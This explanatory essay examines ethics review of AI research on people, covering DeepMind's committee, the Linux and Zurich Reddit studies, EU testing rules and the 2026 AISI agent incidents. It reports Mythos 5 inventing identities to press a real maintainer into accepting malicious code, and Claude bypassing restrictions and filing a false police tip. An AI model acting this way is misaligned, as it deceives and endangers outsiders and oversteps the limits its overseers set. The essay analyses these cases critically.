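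The players were human subjects because the researchers studied their preferences and how they moved around the kitchen. A short, harmless game with consenting adults fits the US exemption for benign behavioral interventions very closely, but DeepMind still had its ethics committee review the study.

Koster and colleagues' economic game was much larger, with 4,952 participants. In each group of four, players received money from a shared pool and chose how much to give back. What they returned grew by 40 percent, up to a limit on the pool's size. The researchers compared several rules for dividing the pool, including one that an AI had learned. Another rule gave players money in proportion to what each had returned in the previous round. Under that rule, some players soon got nothing, and none of the 40 groups in the first experiment finished with all four still active. The AI's rule produced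 more money in total and shared it more equally than the proportional rule.

Participants' bonuses depended on what they kept, so the rule they happened to get affected their pay. An ethics committee would want assurance that the unluckiest players still earned a reasonable amount. Koster and colleagues also trained simulated players to imitate real ones, and later retrained their AI on all the data collected. The players' moves were therefore both evidence about people and training data, which makes it hard to classify participants as either research subjects or data workers.

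Akbulut and colleagues gave the committee a harder case to review. In nine studies, they tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, using 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them toward one choice. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with about half of these people, and not to deceive the other half. A control group read cards that also favored one side.

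In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8 percent did when they had not. The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. The model was most effective at influencing people on investments and least effective on health.

The experiments required a good deal of deception. The researchers invented nonprofits and invited participants to give up part of a bonus to support them. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look the nonprofits up. In the finance and health studies, they told participants that they were testing a new AI platform, but the funds and supplements were fictitious. Afterwards, every participant had to complete a debriefing with a video, written explanations and a quiz to check their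 understanding. The main text of the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 persuasion paper describes no debriefing as thorough.

Under the Common Rule, a study like this could use the exemption for benign interventions only if participants had agreed in advance to be misled. Even then, a reviewer might doubt that secretly trying to manipulate someone's financial judgment is benign. Akbulut and colleagues considered causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they used small sums and imaginary products. The results are therefore weaker evidence about manipulation when someone's savings are at stake.

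DeepMind could have called the work product testing, since it first published results from this method in 2025 in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its safety tests. But the work is also research under the federal definition, because Akbulut and colleagues wanted to know how manipulation varies between subjects and countries, and they offered their method to other developers. DeepMind's decision to send it to HuBREC is good evidence that the committee sees at least some of the company's commercially important work.

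### Employees as volunteers

DeepMind's own staff were the participants in a 2024 pilot study that HuBREC had given a favorable opinion (number 24001). *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that offered to show users what its offensive-language filter had blocked and let them relax the filter. Such filters often also block harmless uses of words such as "queer". Thirty volunteers each talked to a language model about "identity", once with an ordinary filter and once with the adjustable one. In the 27 usable cases, people given the chance to see a blocked reply always took it. They rated the adjustable version 66.8 out of 100 for usability, compared with 58.9 for the ordinary one.

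McKee, who coauthored the pilot, had warned in the 2023 guidelines that coercion can be a concern when researchers recruit participants at their own company. Even without a threat, a junior employee may worry that refusing a colleague will look unhelpful, or hope that agreeing will be remembered.

Some features of the pilot made pressure to participate less likely. The researchers posted a general request in internal chat channels rather than recruiting through managers. The session took about half an hour. The consent materials warned volunteers that they might see offensive content, and volunteers acknowledged that they could leave at any point without penalty.

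The recruitment was less careful in other ways. Volunteers had to message one of the authors to sign up, so the researchers knew who had come forward. The researchers also had a follow-up message asking individual volunteers whether they had finished and adding that every extra response would help. The original request was open to interns who had access to the model, and an intern hoping for a permanent job may find it especially hard to refuse.

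Privacy was also a concern. Chien and colleagues recorded every message in conversations about race, gender and sexuality, then published some of the volunteers' comments without names. One volunteer mentioned racism, sexism and queer identity as topics that mattered to them personally. The team asked no demographic questions, which helped protect the volunteers' privacy, but it had recruited from a few internal groups whose members might recognize one another's opinions.

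DeepMind had a practical reason to use employees, because participants needed the company's permission to use the model. That doesn't explain why the authors handled recruitment themselves. Someone outside the team could have taken the sign-ups and given the authors only code numbers. Chien and colleagues don't say whether HuBREC considered this. Using employees also weakened the science because, as they acknowledge, technology workers don't represent the marginalized groups the tool was meant to help.

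### Which work goes to the committee

DeepMind separates behavioral research from what it calls data enrichment, which Paterson and Hawkins define as tasks that people do to train and validate models, such as labeling data and evaluating a model's answers. DeepMind's ethics committee, HuBREC, oversees experiments in which people are "the subject of study".

Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* gives the fullest account of how DeepMind sorts projects. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, designed the process jointly with DeepMind staff, so its account isn't an independent audit. Every team that wants to collect data from people fills in the same application. A triage stage then determines whether those people are research participants or data enrichment workers. An IRB reviews studies of research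 participants, and representatives of five internal teams, including legal, security and ethics research, review the rest.

DeepMind requires teams, without exception, to pay data workers at least a local living wage and give them a way to contact the researchers. It also bars teams from rejecting large batches of work without a reason, and says it always pays people for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. These are some solid protections, but the process as described doesn't include a reviewer from outside the company.

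DeepMind does not appear to have published a rule for difficult cases. Paterson and Hawkins suggest that research often relies on volunteers while data enrichment workers are paid, but the people who played the cooking game were also paid. The "subject of study" test is more useful, though it raises the same difficulty as the word "about" in the Common Rule. Partnership on AI acknowledges that the distinction between research participants and data enrichment workers is unclear. Sometimes a team wants a worker's instinctive reaction, so no answer is wrong, and the data capture how that person thinks even if the team only wants to train a model.

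For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), researchers asked people to judge answers against specific rules and to try to make the chatbot break them. Sparrow broke the rules in 8 percent of those attempts. Both tasks look like data enrichment under the company's definitions, because the finding is about Sparrow. DeepMind's red-teaming method *STAR* (2024) is harder to classify. It matches annotators to tasks by their demographic group or expertise, and it uses their reasoning to resolve disagreements. This is still data enrichment if the aim is only a more accurate label, but a team that compares how different groups judge the same reply is studying the annotators.

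The manipulation paper contains both kinds of work. Akbulut and colleagues state that HuBREC supervised the study and that earlier versions of the experiments went through the same approval. They also collected 5,401 judgments from crowdworkers, experts and their own team to check whether an AI could reliably spot manipulative tactics. The main text has no separate statement about the review of that work. The crowdworkers were reading manipulative messages, though they had less at stake than the participants who were the targets.

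McKee's guidelines instead define participants as people who "provide or contribute information to researchers", whether or not the information is about them. By that definition, nearly everyone in DeepMind's data enrichment projects could be a participant, and McKee sees a strong argument for including crowdworkers. McKee also rejects the common defense that company research only improves products and so isn't generalizable. One of McKee's reasons is that AI companies say they want to benefit humanity, a much broader goal than improving products. That reason is weak because a company's mission doesn't determine the purpose of each test it runs, such as when an engineer counts refusals only to check one update.

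### Microsoft, Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program is older than DeepMind's committee. McKee dates it to 2013, a year before the dispute over Facebook's emotion study, and groups the two as alternatives to the IRB system. But the Microsoft page McKee cites has "ethics review program & IRB" in its title, so Microsoft seems to have a conventional board as well. A company with its own IRB can more easily take part in federally funded research because it already has a body that can apply the federal criteria.

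After the emotion study, Facebook announced a review process that used a panel of its own staff, including researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists. This panel resembles the committee Calo had proposed a year earlier, and DeepMind's panel for data enrichment, more than it resembles HuBREC. Staff who know the product can spot risks that an outsider would miss, but they all depend on the company for their salaries.

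OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less, and neither appears to have published the membership or responsibilities of a standing committee for research on people. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported IRB approval for work with MIT and Harvard partners, but reported none for the company's own analysis of emotional conversations.

Anthropic called its review of the 2022 red team informal. It may since have adopted a regular procedure for reviewing interviews, surveys and experiments, but if so, it hasn't published the procedure, and outsiders can't compare it with DeepMind's.

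### How independent the committee is

HuBREC's best feature is that its chairs come from outside the company, since even an IRB needs only one outside member. McKee says reviewers should have no stake in the results and should include both scientists and community representatives. He also says institutions should pay reviewers for their time, which is reasonable but gives a company some influence over them, particularly if it can decline to renew their appointments. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the members' names, their terms or how it chooses them, so nobody outside can check for conflicts of interest.

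Under the Common Rule, university officials may block a study that their IRB has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. The IRB can also suspend a study that is causing unexpected harm. It's unclear whether HuBREC can reject a study without being overruled, or suspend one that is under way. An "opinion" sounds like advice, though British health researchers use the same word for approvals they must have before they start. Akbulut and colleagues write of the committee's "supervision", which suggests some continuing role. The published papers can't settle the matter, because a study that the committee refused would probably never be published.

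Who decides which projects reach the committee may matter more than who sits on it. Requiring an application for every project is better than letting researchers decide for themselves whether they need review. But if employees run the triage, they control what the outside academics see. A team under pressure to release a model would have an incentive to describe an experiment as model evaluation. DeepMind could reduce this risk with little effort by giving HuBREC a regular list of the projects sent elsewhere and the right to review any of them.

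DeepMind's researchers disclose more about ethics review than most AI researchers do. McKee used a language model to search 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences and found 838 that had collected new data from people. Only about 26 percent of those reported an independent ethics review. McKee asks authors to give the reviewing body's name, its decision and the case number, and both the cooking paper and the employee pilot do so. Akbulut and colleagues name the committee but give no case number in their main text. A case number is of limited use without a public register of what the committee asked researchers to change.

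DeepMind has been much more open before. In 2016, its health division announced a panel of outside reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed its nine members in a public annual report. DeepMind Health (2017) then published a reply that summarized the panel's criticisms, including a lack of clarity in its original data-sharing agreement with a London hospital trust, and set out what it would change. The panel reviewed a business rather than individual experiments, but it shows that a company can publish its reviewers' criticisms and still keep some information confidential.

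Researchers may want to appeal a refusal, and participants may want to complain about a study that the committee approved. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a procedure for either. It guarantees data workers a way to contact the researchers, which helps when a task breaks or a payment is late, but much less when the complaint is about the researchers. Participants need to be able to reach the committee directly. Researchers' appeals should go to other independent reviewers, because the committee's outside members would have little power if a manager could overrule it.

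### Expertise and permanence

Supporters of voluntary review say it is faster and better informed than ordinary ethics review. McKee notes a common complaint that American IRBs have come to care more about procedure than ethics, and warns that institutional committees may not know what the newest models can do. A board that has never seen a chatbot turn abusive may approve a study that lacks a filter on the chatbot's output, or reject a harmless study out of caution. HuBREC's members can apply what they learn from one DeepMind study to the next, and the company can show them an unreleased model in confidence.

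Expertise is a better reason than speed for a company to keep its own ethics committee. Paterson and Hawkins report that clearer guidelines made DeepMind's approval process more efficient, but they give no approval times, and commercial IRBs already offer decisions within a few weeks.

However, a company can narrow or abolish a voluntary committee whenever it likes. Google DeepMind could narrow HuBREC's role by classifying more experiments as data enrichment, while keeping the committee's name and chairs. There is also a precedent for abolition: the health panel ended, through no fault of its members, soon after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

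HuBREC has lasted far longer and was still supervising politically and commercially sensitive experiments in 2026, about seven years after DeepMind set it up. The company evidently finds it useful or at least tolerable, but participants can't rely on DeepMind continuing to support it. DeepMind could give them firmer protection by publishing the committee's charter, promising notice before any change to it, and stating in the consent form that the committee can stop a study. Participants might then be able to enforce that promise, even where no research law applies.

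## Experiments and tests on people who never agreed to take part

Google DeepMind's ethics committee, like most, reviews studies whose participants have signed up. Other people are included in research without being asked. University researchers have secretly tested software maintainers and members of an online debating forum. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) contacted strangers nobody had planned to involve.

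### Flawed code for Linux maintainers

Linux is the free software at the core of most web servers and all Android phones. Anyone can email a proposed change to its maintainers, who read the code and accept or reject it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a dishonest contributor could get them to accept a security flaw. They sent a handful of small changes under invented names, each of which appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a worse one. If a maintainer approved a change by email, the researchers planned to point out the flaw at once and send a correct version, so that no bad code would reach users.

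Wu and Lu didn't consult an IRB beforehand because they did not think they were doing human research. The university's IRB considered the study afterwards and agreed. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* (2021) reports that finding but also mentions an "IRB-exempt letter". Exempt research does have human subjects, so the two are different findings, and the mix-up makes it hard to tell how the board reasoned.

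The dispute escalated in April 2021, when a student in the same lab sent in more faulty changes. The student said they came from a new bug-finding tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, suspected another experiment and announced a ban on contributions from the whole university. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. Linux developers then rechecked more than 400 past changes from the university and found most of them sound. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid change in the original experiment.

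### Whether the maintainers were human subjects

The researchers plainly interacted with the maintainers, since they wrote to them on purpose. The dispute is over whether they obtained information about the maintainers. Wu and Lu said they were studying the process for reviewing changes, not anyone's behavior, and that they collected no personal information. They named nobody and drew no conclusions about any individual reviewer. On this view, a maintainer's reply is information about the review process, just as the pharmacist's count of doses is information about the stock.

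The comparison is weak because Wu and Lu hid an error to see whether people would miss it. Code review is largely people reading code, so measuring how often it catches flaws partly measures how well those people read. As in a drug trial, it doesn't matter that the researchers had no interest in particular individuals.

Economists do something similar when they send employers made-up job applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more calls than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. That result is about how employers behave, even though the researchers didn't judge any single employer. The Minnesota board's answer is defensible if "about" is read narrowly, but the opposite answer is better.

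If the board had treated the maintainers as subjects, the study could not have used the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, because the maintainers hadn't agreed to take part. The board would have had to decide whether to waive consent, and it could reasonably have accepted that warning the maintainers would ruin the test. But a few senior Linux developers could have approved and watched the experiment without alerting everyone else, much as companies get management's approval before testing their staff with fake scam emails. Wu and Lu conceded in their apology that they should have found a way to consult the community.

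### AI accounts on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum that had about 3.8 million members at the time, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the persuader a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich, who have not made their names public, used fake accounts to post AI-written replies there. The news site 404 Media reported more than 1,700 of these comments. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

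The researchers compared generic arguments, arguments in the forum's usual style, and arguments tailored to the poster. For the tailored ones, a second model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. Some comments used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said a person had checked every comment before posting it.

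In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI replies earned deltas, which users award to replies that change their view, at three to six times the rate of human ones. This is weak evidence that AI argues better than people, because the AI replies drew on invented experiences that an honest human debater wouldn't have. The experiment could not separate the quality of an argument from the sympathy or authority gained through a false identity.

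These forum users would be human subjects under the US definition. The researchers contacted them, changed what they read, and recorded whether they changed their minds. Because the study was based on interaction, it makes no difference that the posts were public. The guesses about ethnicity and politics were also new information about the posters, much like the labels OpenAI attached to ChatGPT users.

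### Advice that nobody had to follow

A faculty ethics committee at Zurich reviewed the plans in 2024 and warned that this part of the project would be exceptionally challenging. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not comply fully with the rules, and they told users nothing during the experiment. The university said that the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for how they carry out a project.

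Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval from an official ethics committee for research on diseases or on the structure and function of the human body, so it almost certainly did not cover an experiment that involved arguing with people on a forum. Data protection law probably covered the guesses about users' politics and ethnicity but, as in Britain, was poorly suited to judging the use of false identities.

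The plans may also have changed after the review. The forum's moderators said the researchers had told the committee they would use arguments based on general values, then switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. An American IRB has to approve such a change before researchers make it. Even a committee that can only advise could ask researchers to report changes, since advice about a different experiment is of little use.

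The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university.

The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university first replied that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the ethics committee said it would review projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Withholding the paper did not help the people who had already argued with the fake accounts, but it discourages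 other teams from ignoring an ethics committee, because they can no longer count on publishing the results.

### When a board can approve deception

Research boards approve some studies that use deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress, and they must explain the deception as early as they can. The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent have a similar effect.

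The Linux study comes fairly close to meeting these standards. It was short, it involved nothing personal, and the researchers planned to reveal the flaws. A careful board would have required them to get permission from someone in charge and to explain the study fully to every maintainer afterwards.

The Zurich experiment is much harder to justify, mainly because less deceptive methods existed. OpenAI had tested its models' arguments using copied posts from the same forum, without replying to the people who wrote them. Participants in the UK AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments weren't told whether a human or a machine was trying to persuade them, but they had agreed to take part.

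The best defense of the Zurich design doesn't justify its false identities. Paid volunteers may not argue as people do when they care about an issue, so a field experiment may be the only way to learn what AI persuasion does outside a study with volunteers. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission, avoided painful topics and told each user afterwards. If the moderators had refused, the experiment would have been impracticable for a reason that an ethics board should respect.

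### AI agents that reached outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

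In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The target and method were much like those in the Linux study, but no researcher had chosen either. The attempt also involved other people, including a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only inside a secure environment built for the purpose.

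AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to find out the most the models could do. Open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests then but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

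Anthropic disclosed milder incidents of its own on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, and described the impact as minimal.

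Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, which Philadelphia's police department identified as its own. The model filled in a form there suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The department said in a statement, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators."

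### Whether the outsiders were human subjects

The Common Rule probably doesn't apply to these tests, but its definitions still help to sort the cases.

The rule describes interaction as contact between an investigator and a subject. Nobody at AISI wrote to the maintainer, but its agent did, and the agent could be considered AISI's instrument, as an automated email survey is a psychologist's. The comparison fits the Zurich experiment, where researchers selected the forum and checked each comment. It fits AISI less well, because staff there learned of the messages only after an alarm about unusual internet traffic. Still, the definition of a human subject does not explicitly require the investigator to intend the contact, so the lack of intent isn't a complete defense.

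AISI has a better argument based on the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether a model could break into a simulated network. The maintainer's reactions were not part of that question and ended up in the transcript by accident, along with whatever the agent had found out about the people it researched. On the most natural reading, the maintainer was not a subject of the July test, even though the messages were at least as deceptive as those in the Linux study.

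The false tip is an easier case. Anthropic meant the model to use real web pages, so it planned for some contact with outside organizations, but not for a false report to the police. Nobody answered the tip, and Anthropic obtained no information about a living person from it. The murder victim cannot be a human subject, because the rule covers only living individuals. The relatives and detectives whom a believable tip could have hurt weren't subjects either, since Anthropic learned nothing about them. The definition therefore offers no protection here, although the possible harm to people is obvious.

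### Studying the replies afterwards

An accident can become research when someone later studies the records. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) analyzed the July transcript for AISI to find out why the model had attacked a real person. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character during the test, and the investigators wanted to know whether it had any good reason to do so.

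The investigators listed 15 bad reasons that models gave. Several relied on facts about the maintainer, such as a profile that mentioned AI coding tools or invited contributions. The investigators therefore had to analyze information about a living person, and some of them knew who the person was. But they used those facts to judge the model's reasoning, and they concluded nothing about the maintainer except what they already knew, that this was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The maintainer probably did not meet the definition of a human subject, though a cautious reviewer could disagree.

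A study of what made the maintainer suspicious would be different. Researchers who compared the messages people believed with the ones they rejected would be studying those people, even if the data came from an accident. The maintainer would then be a human subject if the researchers used private messages in which someone could readily recognize the maintainer. The maintainer might not be one if the researchers used comments on a public web page and had nothing to do with the original contact. The same gap lets one team collect crowdworkers' data and another study the workers.

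Järviniemi and colleagues let only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic see the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted versions. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. In their main text, the investigators do not mention asking the maintainer's permission for any of this.

Their follow-up experiments involved no outsiders. The researchers recreated the situation with simulated websites and no internet access, then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers added a section stating that it must not attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

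### An accident that evaluators can now expect

No consent form could have covered the July contact, because AISI didn't know that the agent would write to anyone, let alone whom. The main difference from planned deception is that a board can't approve a lie that a model generates halfway through a task. When researchers plan to use a false identity, they can describe it in advance, and the board can weigh it and insist on an explanation afterwards.

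A reviewer could have examined the setup beforehand, although AISI's ethics committee seems to review only studies with recruited participants. AISI had combined open internet access, disabled filters and a very hard task, with no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

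Evaluators now have much less excuse for being surprised when a model targets outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and six of them tried at least occasionally to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in 32 percent. Anthropic's later models rarely or never did, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the investigators could not tell how much the models had improved. An evaluator who gives a model with such a record unrestricted internet access is taking a known risk with other people's time and property.

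### What protected people in practice

Ethics committees protected hardly anyone in these cases. The Linux maintainers relied on their own code review and then on their power to refuse the university's contributions. Reddit's users relied on their moderators and the company's rules, which took effect only after the experiment ended. In July 2026, the maintainer's judgment stopped the most serious attempt, and an alarm from AISI's general security monitoring exposed it.

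AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. It then worked with GitHub, the website where the project kept its code, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. AISI also published a report within about a week. No university gave the users in the Zurich study or the Linux maintainers a report that quickly.

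AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI has been introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This is much sounder than asking the model to be careful, since the clarifications achieved little in the follow-up experiments.

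Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It had already built an automatic check, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test or use unexpected internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. That check might not have caught the false tip, because the model was supposed to have web access.

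Notification was slower in Philadelphia. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, more than eleven weeks after the model submitted the form. The delay did no harm because a spam filter had caught the tip, but a detective who acted on it could have wasted a good deal of work or upset a family in that time.

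### Should bystanders count as subjects?

The case for counting bystanders as subjects starts with fairness. Unlike a paid volunteer, the maintainer had no chance to read about the risks or refuse, and got nothing in return. IRBs weigh risks to subjects, so they may not consider risks to bystanders at all. Treating bystanders as subjects would require researchers to keep those risks low, and would entitle bystanders to an explanation and someone to complain to.

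There is a precedent for protecting people who never signed up for a study. In the late 1990s, a father in Virginia read a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a study of twins. It included questions about his health, such as whether he had suffered from depression. He complained, and federal officials found that the university's IRB should have considered whether relatives like him were also human subjects. But the researchers had set out to collect private facts about relatives. The precedent supports protecting people about whom researchers deliberately collect information, and few of the people an AI agent might bother by accident fit that description.

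The main objection to treating every accidental recipient of a message as a research subject is practical. An agent with internet access could reach almost anyone, so an evaluator would need consent from an unlimited group of strangers, or a waiver covering all of them. IRBs also know little about isolating computers from the internet, so the rule would fill their agendas with security problems they can't solve. It would still miss incidents in ordinary product testing.

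Other fields protect outsiders without calling them subjects. In the United States, institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic research must have a biosafety committee, with at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The committee checks how the experiment is contained, but nobody asks the neighbors for consent. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as ethical guidance for computer research, asks researchers to identify everyone their work could harm, including people they never deal with directly.

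That model suits agent tests better than the Common Rule does. A reviewer with security expertise would ask what the agent can reach, who could get hurt, how fast someone can stop it and who will tell the people affected. These questions apply to both research and product testing, whether publicly or privately funded. But the Common Rule doesn't require a company to appoint such a reviewer, and one who works for the evaluator may accept too much risk to keep the test realistic.

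The argument against counting bystanders as human subjects is much weaker when researchers choose their targets or study how people responded. The experiments on the Linux maintainers and the Reddit users were designed around their reactions, so these people were not bystanders. The same would be true of the maintainer in the July incident if someone decided to study the replies. The practical objection would no longer apply either, because the researchers would know whom to ask for consent.

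## EU and Chinese rules that reach private companies

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, so apart from a few state laws, most AI companies can decide for themselves whether anyone reviews their experiments. The European Union and China have rules that apply regardless of who funds the research. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing certain risky AI products on people, and China's ethics measures require committees to review a wide range of research and development. A persuasion experiment could need two approvals in Beijing even if it needs no official approval in Paris.

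### What the AI Act covers and leaves out

The AI Act binds companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit, and influencing how people vote. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

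The Act exempts systems and models built and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system before its release, but testing in real world conditions "shall not be covered by that exclusion," according to the text reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

The EU's AI Act nearly reverses the American approach. It exempts systems built purely for scientific research but can cover product tests on people, whereas the Common Rule covers studies that aim to produce general knowledge and leaves out product testing. A university that builds an exam-marking system only to study how students react to harsh grades is probably outside the Act, while a company that tests one it plans to sell is not.

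### Testing on people under Articles 60 and 61

Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before release. They apply outside "regulatory sandboxes", where companies develop products under an authority's supervision. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the aim is to get products to market faster while guaranteeing safeguards for the people affected.

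A firm that has built software to rank job applicants may want to test it at a real employer in Spain before selling it. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the firm must first write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and send it to Spain's market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The authority must approve the test, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The firm must also register the test in an EU database.

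The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The firm can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why. The firm must sign an agreement with the employer on who is responsible for what, and both must have qualified people oversee the test. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the software's decisions, so that nobody permanently loses a job because of an experimental ranking.

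The applicants must give informed consent before they take part. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* quotes the Act's definition, under which people must first learn everything about the test that is relevant to their decision. Under *Article 61*, they must also learn how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed and whom to contact, and they get a copy of the dated consent record. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the firm to delete their personal data immediately. So in practice, the employer needs another way to assess anyone who refuses.

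The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement. If asking for consent would make a policing system impossible to test, the company can test it without consent, but neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterwards. Tests of policing and border systems are recorded in a non-public part of the database. Article 60 has no equivalent of the waiver that an American IRB can grant for a low-risk study, so a company can't secretly test a hiring tool on applicants because telling them would spoil the results.

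Authorities can inspect a test without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in real-world testing, which avoids the American argument over whether data are "about" the person. In other ways, it protects subjects less than the American rules do. Article 60 doesn't create an ethics committee, and leaves any ethical review to other laws. It requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but unlike the Common Rule, it doesn't mention poverty, which matters more for crowdworkers.

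### Which dates apply

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on July 27 and amended the Act. The amendment extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

A new Article 60a covers products regulated under separate sectoral laws, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The framework must require a plan agreed with the authority, along with most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent. It need not require the system's decisions to be reversible, presumably because some, such as braking a car, cannot be undone.

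The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules on testing therefore started well before these duties, even though the tests are meant to check compliance with them.

This gives the firm an awkward incentive to launch its software rather than test it. Until December 2027, the Spanish test needs the authority's approval and every applicant's consent, but the firm could put the same software on the market without meeting the main high-risk requirements. A system released before that date also stays exempt from most of those requirements until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. Meyer's complaint about the outcry over Facebook, that people object to experiments but not to launches, fits this period of the AI Act fairly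 well.

### Red-teaming, rater studies and chatbot trials

Most of the cases that matter to AI labs depend on the Act's definition of real-world testing. The definition covers temporary testing of a system for its "intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

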